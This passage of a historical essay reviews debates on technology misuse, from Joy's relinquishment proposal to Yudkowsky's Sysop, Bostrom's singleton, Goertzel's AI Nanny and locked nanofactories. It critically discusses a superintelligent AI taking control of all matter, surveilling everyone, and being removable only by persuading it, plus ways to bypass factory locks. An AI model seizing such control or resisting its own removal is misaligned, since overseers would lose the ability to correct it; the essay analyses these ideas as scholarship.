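Most of Joy's critics accepted that the danger was real. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had started Joy worrying in a 1998 conversation, wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy about the remedy. Like Drexler, he saw no obvious place to stop, because many separate projects were working toward smaller parts. He argued that a ban on the whole field would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise."

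Max More, the editor of *Extropy*, had made a harsher case in May in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He put the chance of a successful global ban at practically zero because the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else. He also considered relinquishment unethical, since billions of people would go on suffering from diseases and aging that the forbidden research might cure. Forcing everyone to comply, he thought, would produce a "frightening dystopia."

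Freitas and Merkle later reduced the argument to two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. If both are true, a ban would leave attackers with weapons and the public without defenses.

They supported this with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain prohibited private experiments with explosives and rockets, and German missiles later bombarded London "rather than the other way around." The example is weak because nearly seventy years separate the law from the missiles, a government built the missiles, and British rockets would not have shot them down. The general argument works only where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers and can turn it into a working defense.

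The argument also applies better to governments than to individuals. A hostile state can continue forbidden research in secret, but a lone attacker usually cannot do original research and has to rely on what others have published or sold. If responsible laboratories never invent an assembler, someone like Kaczynski is unlikely to invent one alone. Even a ban that some states broke might therefore protect people from lone attackers for a long time, until the results of a secret state program leaked.

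The critics did accept some bans. Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators must get their instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying them. Max More accepted such measures where safer routes to the same benefits existed, but he doubted that careless or hostile developers would follow them.

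Freitas and Merkle wanted a legal ban on the most dangerous machines and graded regulation for the rest. They compared this approach with the rules for explosives, which let anyone buy a highway flare, license professionals to handle larger fireworks, and restrict nuclear explosives to a few states. But they conceded that a small criminal minority would break the rules, as drug users do. Society can survive such violations, as it survives arson, only while each one does limited harm.

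Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, returned to the problem of individuals who break the law. He argued that every existing defense against harmful biological replicators has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well. This is less reassuring than he intended, because the existing defenses include medicine and public health, and COVID-19 killed millions of people despite them, though no one had designed it to evade them.

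Kurzweil's example of a working defense was the one against computer viruses. He estimated that the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses don't kill, but argued that this makes people more willing to write them and keeps the response relaxed, and that a lethal threat would bring a far stronger response. He may be right about the response, but an average over thousands of attacks is a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be, and users can restore a computer from a backup. The example also shows that many people will release a self-copying program out of mischief. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, worried about such people. It thought gray goo would have little value to terrorists except for blackmail, but that some hobbyists might be unable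 to resist the challenge of making it.

### Whether institutions would adapt

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together about the social side of information technology, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that families would heat their homes and power their cars with uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 US nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. In both cases the forecasters had extended a technical trend and ignored costs, politics and public opposition. Brown and Duguid also cited genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until boycotts, protests and regulators stopped much of it within a few years.

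They also thought replication would be harder than Joy supposed. A replicator depends on its surroundings, and the first artificial ones would work only in carefully controlled conditions, which people could use to contain them. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. Laboratories also monitor one another, and the knowledge they share can help them develop countermeasures.

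These are good reasons to doubt that a laboratory accident would end the world, and they apply to companies too. A seed company needs customers, so a boycott can change what it does. But a person planning mass murder has no customers and may have no colleagues. He would not mind if his virus died out after killing most of its hosts, and he could choose conditions in which it spreads well. Brown and Duguid agreed in a footnote that people like Kaczynski who cut themselves off from others can be a serious threat, "though hardly to society as a whole." That was true of a man with mail bombs. Joy asked whether it would still be true if the man had a replicator, and Brown and Duguid simply assumed that it would.

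Not all of their technical forecasts have held up. In 2001 they thought machines were nowhere near ordinary conversation, which AI systems now handle easily. This shows that new abilities can arrive sooner than experts expect, leaving institutions less time to adapt, but it doesn't refute their point about institutions.

Brown and Duguid's warning about overreaction has held up better. They feared that an exaggerated threat from technology would make people treat civil liberties as a luxury, just as Thomas Malthus's reasoning that population would far outrun the food supply had helped to justify Britain's harsh Poor Laws. Joy's proposal carries that risk, because it would require inspecting laboratories and computer networks everywhere, perhaps forever, to stop something that might never be possible.

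### Joy on shields and a head start

Joy thought the defenses his critics relied on would themselves be dangerous. In his *Wired* essay he wrote that nothing could prevent an active shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere it was supposed to protect. After reading Freitas's proposals, he replied that such a shield was "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle).

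"Nothing could prevent it" is too strong. If Freitas's robots occasionally destroyed a healthy cell by mistake, hardly anyone would notice, because organisms lose cells all the time. He also preferred robots that could not copy themselves, so a few faulty ones would not multiply. The serious danger is an error that all of them share. If 10²¹ robots run the same program, a bad update could make them attack wheat or people everywhere at once. An attacker who took control of them could do the same, and a single person would then have the power that the shield was meant to keep from individuals.

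By late 2003 Joy sounded closer to his critics. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that these technologies won't stop themselves, so people should do whatever they can "to give the good guys a head start." They interpret this as an admission that relinquishment had failed, but his remark fits at least as well with the policy of delay that Drexler proposed in 1986.

Joy gave another version of his argument in a later TED talk, which Chris Peterson, Drexler's co-author, excerpted for the Foresight Institute in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*. Joy said that more technology cannot solve a problem in how people manage technology. He argued that if people release unlimited power, a very small number will abuse it, and "we can't fight at a million-to-one disadvantage." He now asked for better policy, including the use of markets, instead of a general halt to research.

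### Which premises survive

Joy's claim that knowledge would be enough looks too strong, at least for nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but 26 years later nobody has built one. Even a complete design would be useless without a machine that could build it. The claim fits biology better, because living cells already do the copying, though a biologist still needs skill and equipment.

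Joy's point about self-replication has held up well. Freitas showed that replicators could not consume the planet in a day without being noticed, at least with the energy use he assumed. That rules out the most famous version of the danger, but not a weapon that replicates just enough to kill people. Joy's only support for assuming that someone would use such a weapon was the example of one murderer and a novel, so the assumption needs much better evidence than he gave.

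These premises don't justify banning whole fields, since that would block a great deal of medicine and some people would probably evade the ban. But banning a particular product can make sense if it has few uses except harm and defenders don't need to build it. Foraging replicators fit that description. More recently, biologists made a similar judgment when they asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Even Joy's critics supported bans of this kind. Such a ban works best before anyone has built the product, when a lone attacker has nothing to copy.

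## 1998 to 2011: a superintelligent guardian and the case against one

Yudkowsky wanted people to keep their powerful tools while a benevolent superintelligence stopped them from attacking one another, whereas bans and restricted machines keep weapons out of people's hands. This was partly because, in 1998, he expected gray goo within a few years of 2000 and thought that trying to slow nanotechnology would only put it in Saddam Hussein's hands. He therefore wanted someone to build a superhuman AI first. He said he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

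Billy Brown, who quoted these remarks in a mailing-list reply late that year, did not "trust any single being with unlimited power." He thought the Singularity was more likely to go well for people if a large community of roughly equal individuals brought it about, because they would restrain one another. He also doubted that anyone could get far ahead. He expected progress in small steps, because even a fairly specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle.

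A balance like this protects people against a would-be ruler, who has to defeat everyone else and usually wants to survive. It protects them less against someone who only wants to destroy. Equally powerful neighbors can punish an attacker afterward, but a person who expects to die has little reason to fear punishment, so only good enough defenses can prevent the attack.

### One aggressor is enough

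Yudkowsky described his guardian most fully in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in polises, computers perhaps a few meters across that each hold trillions of minds or more. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and the polises live in peace. Yudkowsky wrote that "it only takes one aggressor to make a war," and he thought Egan had skipped the question of why there would be peace.

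Yudkowsky supposed that people keep creating superintelligences, and that each one runs its own polis according to its creators' idea of good behavior. Most are good, and now and then one is evil but keeps to itself. Eventually one is an aggressor and absorbs everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind the defenses of an existing superintelligence. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards, where "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades." The aggressor in his example is an AI, but it could get its aims from the person who made it.

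The comparison overstates how certain the outcome is. A deck has exactly one ace of spades, so anyone who keeps turning cards will reach it within 52. Nobody knows how many of the minds that people might create would be aggressors, or whether builders would get better at avoiding them. A small chance of creating an aggressor adds up over many attempts if it stays the same, but Yudkowsky did not show that it would.

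He also assumed that the good AIs would stay in their polises while somebody built the aggressor. If they agreed to inspect every new mind before anyone switched it on, they could stop the sequence, and together they would be doing much of what he wanted one guardian to do. His argument therefore supports controlling the creation of new superintelligences more strongly than it supports giving that control to a single machine.

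Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if defenses were perfect. Nobody would need to fear invaders, but people could do whatever they liked behind their own defenses. The rulers of a "hell polis" might create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and by assumption nobody outside could break in to help. This goes beyond the usual worry about misuse, in which an attacker threatens people who already exist, because someone with enough computing power could create his own victims.

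### How a Sysop would work

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly superintelligence would probably solve both problems by becoming the Sysop, a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." People could ask it for almost anything, including to become superintelligent themselves. But it would refuse to kill someone for them, give them more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or turn another person into software against that person's will.

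An aggressor could not start a war because the Sysop would control the matter he needed for weapons. Communities could still run by their own rules on top of the Sysop, but it would step in if someone set up rules that let him create and abuse a conscious being. It would also keep a presence on Earth, which Yudkowsky hoped would be unobtrusive, to make sure nobody created an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

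The Sysop might be invisible most of the time to people who hated interference. Yudkowsky imagined a man who can do anything he wants with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. He then gets an "illegal operation" error, like the ones computers showed when a program did something forbidden, and the laser does not get built. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that an all-powerful guardian need not meddle in everything.

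A laser aimed at a house is an easy case, but if someone were growing an unfamiliar microbe, the Sysop would have to work out what the microbe could do and perhaps what its owner intended. The Sysop would also have been watching the man with the laser all along, though he might not notice it until he saw the error message.

In Yudkowsky's sketch of how the Sysop might also take over, a Friendly AI would develop nanotechnology as fast as it could, become the Sysop and send tiny machines across the Earth. Each of the six billion people then alive could become software and receive an equal share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. People who became software might copy themselves into poverty within seconds, so he suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should have to give it a minimum amount of computing power.

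This depends on the AI being trustworthy. Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because evolution favored ancestors who did, and that an AI would have no such history. That is a fair reply to the fear that power would corrupt the AI, but an AI could also do terrible things because its makers gave it slightly wrong goals.

In the same work, Yudkowsky mentioned a milder possibility in which Friendly AIs that did not rule anyone could still work eagerly on defenses against nanotechnology and refuse to design weapons. The obvious weakness is that an attacker could use a less capable AI with no conscience. Yudkowsky himself imagined an AI telling an unhappy user to buy one.

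### What would have changed his mind

Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as a prediction about what a Friendly AI would decide, and said its programmers should not make that decision for it. He would give up the prediction if someone showed that neither the deck of cards nor the hell polis was a real problem, or that a Sysop would not help.

Yudkowsky listed other claims that, if true, would favor many independent civilizations. It might be that no single entity can be trusted with power, that relying on a single system is unsafe, or that imposing any one basic moral rule on everyone is wrong. The total frustration of people who hate Sysops might also outweigh the suffering of victims in hell polises. He called all of these claims factual, but whether it is wrong to impose a single rule is a moral question, and more facts might not settle it.

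In March 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that if some catastrophe broke the arrangement, the AI would stop being a Sysop and let people leave without it. Torture might then return to the universe, but the alternative would be extinction. This makes the Sysop less rigid than nanarchy, the earlier proposal to have machines police people automatically under fixed rules, but the Sysop itself would decide whether to end its rule.

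### The 2001 exchange between Atkins and Sandberg

That August, the Sysop came up in a thread about stem cell research on the Extropians mailing list. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, which had published *Creating Friendly AI*, called the Sysop "a pretty well accepted future solar system scenario." Atkins quoted Anders Sandberg's reply, a "Groupthink warning" that only a very small group accepted the idea and that its members spent much of their time talking to each other.

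Atkins did not want to have to constantly protect himself from everyone who could not be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. "All it takes is one Blight to wipe us out," he wrote, borrowing the name of a hostile superintelligence from one of Vinge's novels. He expected the threat to grow as people became more capable. "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" he asked, inviting others to name one. In a later message, he added that avoiding nuclear war so far did not mean people would survive when "6 billion individuals possess far greater powers."

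Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states." He proposed a world that keeps growing and changing, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He called it a "selforganised critical state", a term from physics. The usual example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time until it is so steep that any new grain may start a slide.

The comparison weakens Sandberg's case because a few slides in such a pile are very large, though most are small. In the standard model, the largest can run through the whole pile. A civilization that worked the same way would learn from its many small disasters but might still be destroyed by a large one. Sandberg admitted that his proposal was messy and hard to analyze, which he thought put it at an unfair disadvantage against simple solutions such as a Sysop or Joy's relinquishment. He may be right, but he gave no reason to think that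 the disasters would stay small enough to survive.

His challenge to Atkins's assumptions was stronger. The choice between a Sysop and death makes sense only if some technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and if the only way to handle them is to let as few people as possible have them. Atkins denied relying on either assumption. He said that he would want to prevent even a disaster that killed 100,000 people, and that the Sysop would let everyone have the technology as long as they did not use it against others. The second reply is correct, but the first weakens his case. Societies can survive disasters of that size and learn from them, and only a threat to nearly everyone could justify putting one machine in control of all matter.

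### Threats a guardian could not recognize

Sandberg also doubted that a Sysop could identify every danger. He thought there were probably "undecidable threats", things that no finite amount of computing could show to be dangerous or safe. The Sysop would have to either forbid everything it could not check, which would confine people to a small part of what was possible, or let some threats through.

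This objection has a mathematical basis. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. The same limit applies to most other questions about what programs will eventually do. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything it came across that was no bigger than itself and see what happened. That does not answer the objection, because a simulation shows only what a program has done so far, and a program that has been harmless for a trillion steps may still do harm on the next one.

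But a guardian may not need to predict everything. An operating system cannot predict whether a program will ever try to change another program's memory, so the hardware checks each attempt when it happens and blocks the forbidden ones. An "illegal operation" error for weapons could work the same way. If the Sysop can stop a man when he aims a laser at his neighbor, it would not have to predict whether he will ever build one for an attack.

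This method fails if the harm becomes visible only after it is too late to stop. A person might release a virus that spreads for a year before it makes anyone ill, or run a physics experiment that nobody understands. Undecidable threats are therefore a more serious problem for a guardian that must approve everything in advance than for one fast enough to intervene at the last moment.

Jeff Bone raised a related objection on another mailing list in December 2001. He argued that warning people of a disaster in time would require very detailed simulations, and that physics limits how accurate those can be. Bone was answering a message in which Atkins had argued that preventing 99.999 percent of bad things was a worthy goal, and that even 10 percent would be worthwhile. That is true of murders, but a guardian that stopped 99.999 percent of attempts to end civilization would still miss one in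 100,000, and a single missed attempt might end it.

### The cost of watching everyone

Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. He argued that such rulers fail because they need accurate information about what everybody wants, which no human can have. An AI that tried to collect it would have to process roughly as much information as the rest of society, and it would have to grow each time society became more complex. Either growth would have to stop, or society would use most of its resources to monitor itself.

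Atkins thought the Sysop only had to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being it protected. After evaluating something new, it would store the "recipe" so that it could recognize it next time. Copies of the Sysop could work in different places. He expected its cost to be fairly steady, like that of electricity or government.

Stored recipes would work well against weapons the Sysop had already seen, but an attacker has good reason to invent a new one or to combine several harmless products into something dangerous. Regulators of Drexler's limited assemblers would have had the same difficulty. Atkins was also too quick to separate intelligence from capacity, because even a very intelligent guard needs a great deal of computing power to inspect a billion workshops at once.

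But a Sysop would need much less information than a despot. Someone who plans an economy must know what everyone wants, while a guardian that only prevents coercion needs to know whether an act will harm someone and whether that person has agreed to it. If the guardian used as much computing power as everyone it watched, it would take half of society's total, which would be an enormous burden but still better than extinction. Sandberg's objection shows that a Sysop might need a great deal of computing power, but not that it is impossible.

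### Escape, equality and the power to remove the guardian

Sandberg also worried that a Sysop searching for threats might run into something that would kill everyone because people had not been free to spread out and live independently. Atkins replied that the Sysop would change its mind if the whole scheme failed, and that if it were in trouble it would warn everyone it could, but a warning helps only people who have time to act on it and somewhere to go.

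Eugene Leitl had argued on the same list in October 2000 that people scattered over many habitats in space would be fairly safe from extinction by gray goo or biological weapons, but not from a hostile superintelligence. Settling space is therefore an alternative to a guardian for much of the misuse that worried Drexler and Joy, though it would do little for the billions left on Earth. Under a Sysop, people could still travel, but the Sysop would have to go with them, because any settlement beyond its reach could become a hell polis.

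A subscriber signing as "Reason" objected that the Sysop would itself coerce people, because it would have to stop anyone who tried to replace it with another system. He thought people would most likely go on as they do now, constantly protecting themselves from others they cannot trust, but with better tools. Atkins answered that the Sysop would use force only against people trying to coerce others, and that anyone who wanted to get rid of it could do so by persuading it that this was the most Friendly thing to do.

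That is a weak safeguard if the Sysop's judgment is wrong. A citizen who thinks the Sysop has misunderstood human welfare would have to convince it, and it would judge the citizen's argument by that same misunderstanding.

Atkins had a good answer to the hope that people could protect themselves, and it also applies to Brown's community of equals. After the Singularity, minds would change along with tools, so anyone less intelligent than the most intelligent person could face a weapon he couldn't defend against. The balance would be stable only if everyone somehow stayed equally intelligent permanently, and even then several people could gang up on one. So someone would have to maintain the equality, or some technology would have to make defense easy even for the less intelligent.

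### Coherent extrapolated volition

The Sysop had one main rule, and Yudkowsky came to doubt that he or anyone else should choose such a rule for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not.

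Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. In another example, closer to the problem of misuse, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

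Some people might still want to kill after all this improvement. Everyone else's wishes would probably outweigh theirs, but Yudkowsky refused to guarantee it. If 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish at heart, they might choose a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". Such a rule would permit the hell polis, which was one of his two reasons for wanting a Sysop.

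He could have prevented it by writing a bill of rights into the AI, but he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's improved wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. As a possible last safeguard, a "Last Judge" with an off switch might look at the outcome beforehand and approve or reject it, but not change it.

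The new plan was also only a first step. The AI would ask what humanity wanted to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Yudkowsky liked the idea of living under the first AI for a while, to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up."

This answers an old complaint about automatic guardians, that whoever writes their rules controls everyone. But it means nobody can say beforehand what the guardian would forbid. It also assumes that the wishes of billions of people would come closer together if they all knew more, which no one has shown.

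Yudkowsky was less concerned about terrorists building their own superintelligence. He thought they would lose control of it just as careless university researchers would, and that the researchers were far more likely to build one first.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave arrangements of this kind the general name "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation. A Sysop would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic strong enough to meet the definition. A friendly superintelligence might rule so lightly that people hardly noticed it.

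The term "singleton" is useful because it separates whether the world needs one highest authority from what that authority should be. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of cooperation that independent powers might never solve. He considered it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

Under this definition, a world government that cannot stop one person from making a plague that kills almost everyone is not a singleton, because it cannot prevent threats to its own existence. Calling for a singleton therefore does not explain how anyone would find the plague maker, which is the hard part of the misuse problem.

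Bostrom suggested that a moral code might spread across the world if its followers gave each other preferential treatment, so that joining became in everyone's interest. This would work particularly badly against someone willing to die in his own attack, because he would not care about preferential treatment.

Bostrom was clearer than Yudkowsky about what a world with a single authority, or "singleton", would lose. When a country goes bad today, people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see better societies elsewhere and copy them. None of this would help under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough. This makes Brown's distrust of a single being with unlimited power hard to dismiss, because its mistakes may not be reversible.

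### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted a less powerful, temporary guardian. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he asked readers to consider what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they joined terrorists who wanted to destroy civilization. He argued that technology lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that nobody can stop it or monitor it well enough. He also thought nobody knew how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

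The AI Nanny would be smarter than humans, but not overwhelmingly so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- leaving its goals alone and not making itself rapidly smarter
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- preventing technologies that would threaten its work
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them
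- listening to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The Sysop would let people develop and own dangerous technology as long as they did not use it against others, whereas Goertzel's Nanny could stop them from developing it. His plan is therefore closer to relinquishment with a powerful enforcer. Goertzel doubted that even Kurzweil's narrow bans would work without such an enforcer.

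The time limit is attractive because it makes a bad rule less likely to last forever. But the Nanny would hand over power "to a more intelligent AI", and greater intelligence does not make an AI safe. Someone would still have to decide which AI deserved the power, which is the problem the Nanny was supposed to postpone. People would have up to two centuries to work on it, and Goertzel suggested restarting the Nanny if they failed.

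Goertzel acknowledged the plan's other weaknesses and called it "odious", though he considered government odious too. His answer to the possibility that someone would find a fatal flaw after the Nanny took control was "Oops." The developers might also secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel replied that others might then capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, democratic project would reduce the risk. The first reply is not reassuring, because the torturers would then control the Nanny.

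He also expected a Nanny to be much easier to build than a Friendly AI, because it would not have to keep its goals while rewriting itself to become far more intelligent than its makers. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers did not understand its inner workings well. Developers do not understand the inner workings of the leading AI systems of 2026 well. These systems learn most of their behavior through training, and developers cannot simply enter a list of goals and know that the system will follow it.

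### What Yudkowsky kept and dropped

Yudkowsky's institute soon stopped promoting the Sysop by name. Atkins said in August 2001 that the institute had removed nearly all mention of the idea from its website months earlier, and in December that it aimed to build a low-risk AI that would decide for itself what to become. By 2004 Yudkowsky had also dropped the absolute ban on coercion. He wrote that he used to rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch" but was no longer sure, because people's ability to affect one another without permission is a large part of human life.

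Yudkowsky has changed his mind even more about how to deal with other AI developers. In September 2000 he wrote that coercing them would only make matters worse, and that all he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who recalls hearing him present the Sysop in about 2001, contrasts that talk with his present call for a global ban on superintelligence. To enforce such a ban, governments would have to coerce developers.

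Yudkowsky still believes that a single bad superintelligence would be enough to end everything. He once hoped that a good one would be built first, but the title of his recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal. An effective ban on building superintelligence would also rule out a superintelligent guardian, so people would need some other protection against anyone who misused nanotechnology or biology.

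## Since 2003: restricted nanofactories, decentralized defense and the state of nanotechnology

Engineers could provide some protection without a superintelligence by building restrictions into the manufacturing equipment. Drexler had suggested this in 1986 with his limited assemblers, but assemblers were microscopic, so a thief could easily hide them from inspectors. By 2003 designers had in mind a nanofactory instead, a household appliance about the size of a microwave oven, which would be large enough to lock, register and connect to a network.

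### From free-roaming replicators to desktop factories

A nanofactory would contain huge numbers of fabricators, tiny devices fixed inside it that join molecules. Each fabricator would make a very small part. Larger devices would join these parts into blocks, and the blocks into bigger blocks, until the product was finished. Ralph Merkle developed this arrangement, which engineers call convergent assembly. The factory could make another factory in the same way, but only if someone instructed it to and supplied the power and raw materials.

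In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked through the power supply, the joints between blocks and the damage from background radiation, and argued that the nanofactory should be able to duplicate itself. According to the Foresight Institute's *nanofactory design study prompts concern*, he said that everything except the fabricator was well within the reach of ordinary engineering. The fabricator is a large exception, because it does the chemistry.

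Chris Phoenix and Drexler explained the change of design in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Early work had focused on self-replication because it used living cells as a model, but they now considered swarms of self-copying machines needlessly complicated and inefficient. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) said a part pulled out of a nanofactory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

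Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five abilities that gray goo would have to combine in one small package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and computer, breaking down whatever chemicals it found, and building copies from them. A fabricator does only the last, and only with the factory around it, so a nanofactory could not turn into gray goo by accident.

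Someone could still build gray goo deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they worried more about ordinary weapons, which would be easier to make and attract more money. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from competition between states. Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, warned more directly about individuals: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might."

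### The locked factory

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a way to give everyone a nanofactory without giving everyone weapons. They treated the factory and its products as separate problems. An unrestricted factory can make anything, including more unrestricted factories, so it needs very strict control. A car or chair made by nanotechnology does not manufacture other things, so regulators can judge it on its own merits, much as they do now.

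The scheme has three layers. First, the factory is sealed and reports any attempt to open it. Second, the design software lets users work only with ready-made blocks, each about 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms. A block could hold a motor or a computer and be several times smaller than a bacterium, but it would be too large to take part in biochemical reactions. No block available to ordinary designers could contain machinery for building molecules. Third, the factory must get approval from a central controller each time it makes something. A factory that loses its connection might disable itself permanently.

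Suppose a man wants a swarm of insect-sized drones that find particular people and inject them with poison. If he simply asks for it, he gets nothing, because the central library has no such design. This would stop many people who act on impulse.

Next he designs the drone himself. The software lets him include wings, motors and computers but gives him no way to make the poison, so he leaves the reservoir empty and describes the drone as a tool for vaccinating cattle. Phoenix and Treder wanted an automated check on a design's stored energy, mechanical strength and computing power, but none of these would reveal what he plans to put in the reservoir. A human reviewer might become suspicious, or might approve the drone and the injector separately for two different customers. Their scheme would probably fail most often at this step, and they conceded that product approval depends partly on human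 institutions. But the harm would be limited because the drones could not copy themselves, the authorities would know which factory made them, and the controller could withdraw the design the same day.

He might instead try to bypass the approval process. The library would mark each approved file with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the file. Forging one is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound, so he would have to steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

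His last option is to open the factory and replace its controls before it can raise the alarm. If he fails, the police arrest him, but if he succeeds, he can build an unrestricted factory. If each factory copied itself once an hour, the speed Drexler had calculated for a tabletop factory, one machine would become about 16 million in a day, given enough power and material. The controller could not switch off the copies, because they would no longer respond to its commands.

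So the system can tolerate mistakes in the approval process, but not a failure of the lock or the secret key. Phoenix and Treder thought the control system could be "virtually unbreakable", and cited the methods that protected smart cards and mobile phones. Locks on consumer devices have a poor record, however. Programmers broke the copy protection on DVDs in 1999, and hobbyists have since unlocked many phones and game consoles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of those people had plenty of time and little fear of arrest. Still, a single success would be enough here, and an attacker who took over the central controller could approve his weapon for every factory in the world without having to break the lock on any of them.

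### Black markets and global regulation

Phoenix and Treder worried that if strict restrictions kept people from getting the benefits of nanofactories legally, the unmet demand would "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market." They also expected a second development project to be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. They therefore wanted the first nanofactory to be widely available to the public, so that fewer people would have a reason to develop another.

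Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* describes how this could get worse. Governments and companies restrict the factories too tightly, partly to keep goods scarce and profitable. Smugglers then supply both ordinary citizens and criminals. The authorities respond with more repression, which further increases demand. A report quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* adds that small nanofactories would be "very easy to smuggle, and fully dangerous."

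The 2003 scheme would encourage some of this, because it would use one lock to keep people from making weapons, to collect payment for commercial designs and to enforce local laws. Millions of harmless people would want to break the lock to get a free copy of a coat or a medicine their government had not approved, and their method would also work for the man with the drones. Far fewer people would want to break a lock that blocked only weapons and unrestricted factories, but such a lock would be less attractive to the companies and governments whose support the scheme needs.

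Somebody would also have to run the controller. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, endorsed tamper-proof nanofactories, but only as part of a much larger system. He agreed with Joy that the danger was real and with Joy's critics that a ban would fail, since governments had never managed to prohibit a technology with important peaceful uses. He also pointed out that giving up a technology is dangerous too, since it might be needed against a natural epidemic or an asteroid.

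Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Highly automated systems, including the infrared satellites Freitas had proposed, would watch for signs of trouble. Laboratories would track their materials and vet their workers. He cited a proposal by the biologist George Church to register every DNA synthesizer, fit it with a locator and program it not to make dangerous germs, which would make it close to a locked nanofactory for biology. Public money would pay for defenses, because few companies can profit from preventing something that has never happened.

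Hughes acknowledged that existing agencies had done badly. The United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate fully with inspectors, and neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of its nuclear sites at any time and place. He also admitted that nanotechnology and biology need only very small facilities, which are much harder to detect than a nuclear weapons program. These are serious problems for a plan aimed at individuals, because an inspector could visit every known laboratory and still miss a factory in somebody's garage.

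Part of his answer was that open societies are easier to watch, since unions, journalists and citizens' groups report things that officials miss. That would help against a careless company or a secret government program, but less against a loner with a small machine.

Cowper (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing*, warned against the opposite mistake of simply keeping such powers from the police. He thought that if people felt unsafe, soldiers, private guards or armed neighbors would do the policing instead, and nanofactories could equip vigilantes like an army. He wanted all these groups to work together in a network because he trusted none of them to do the job alone.

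### Watchers that watch one another

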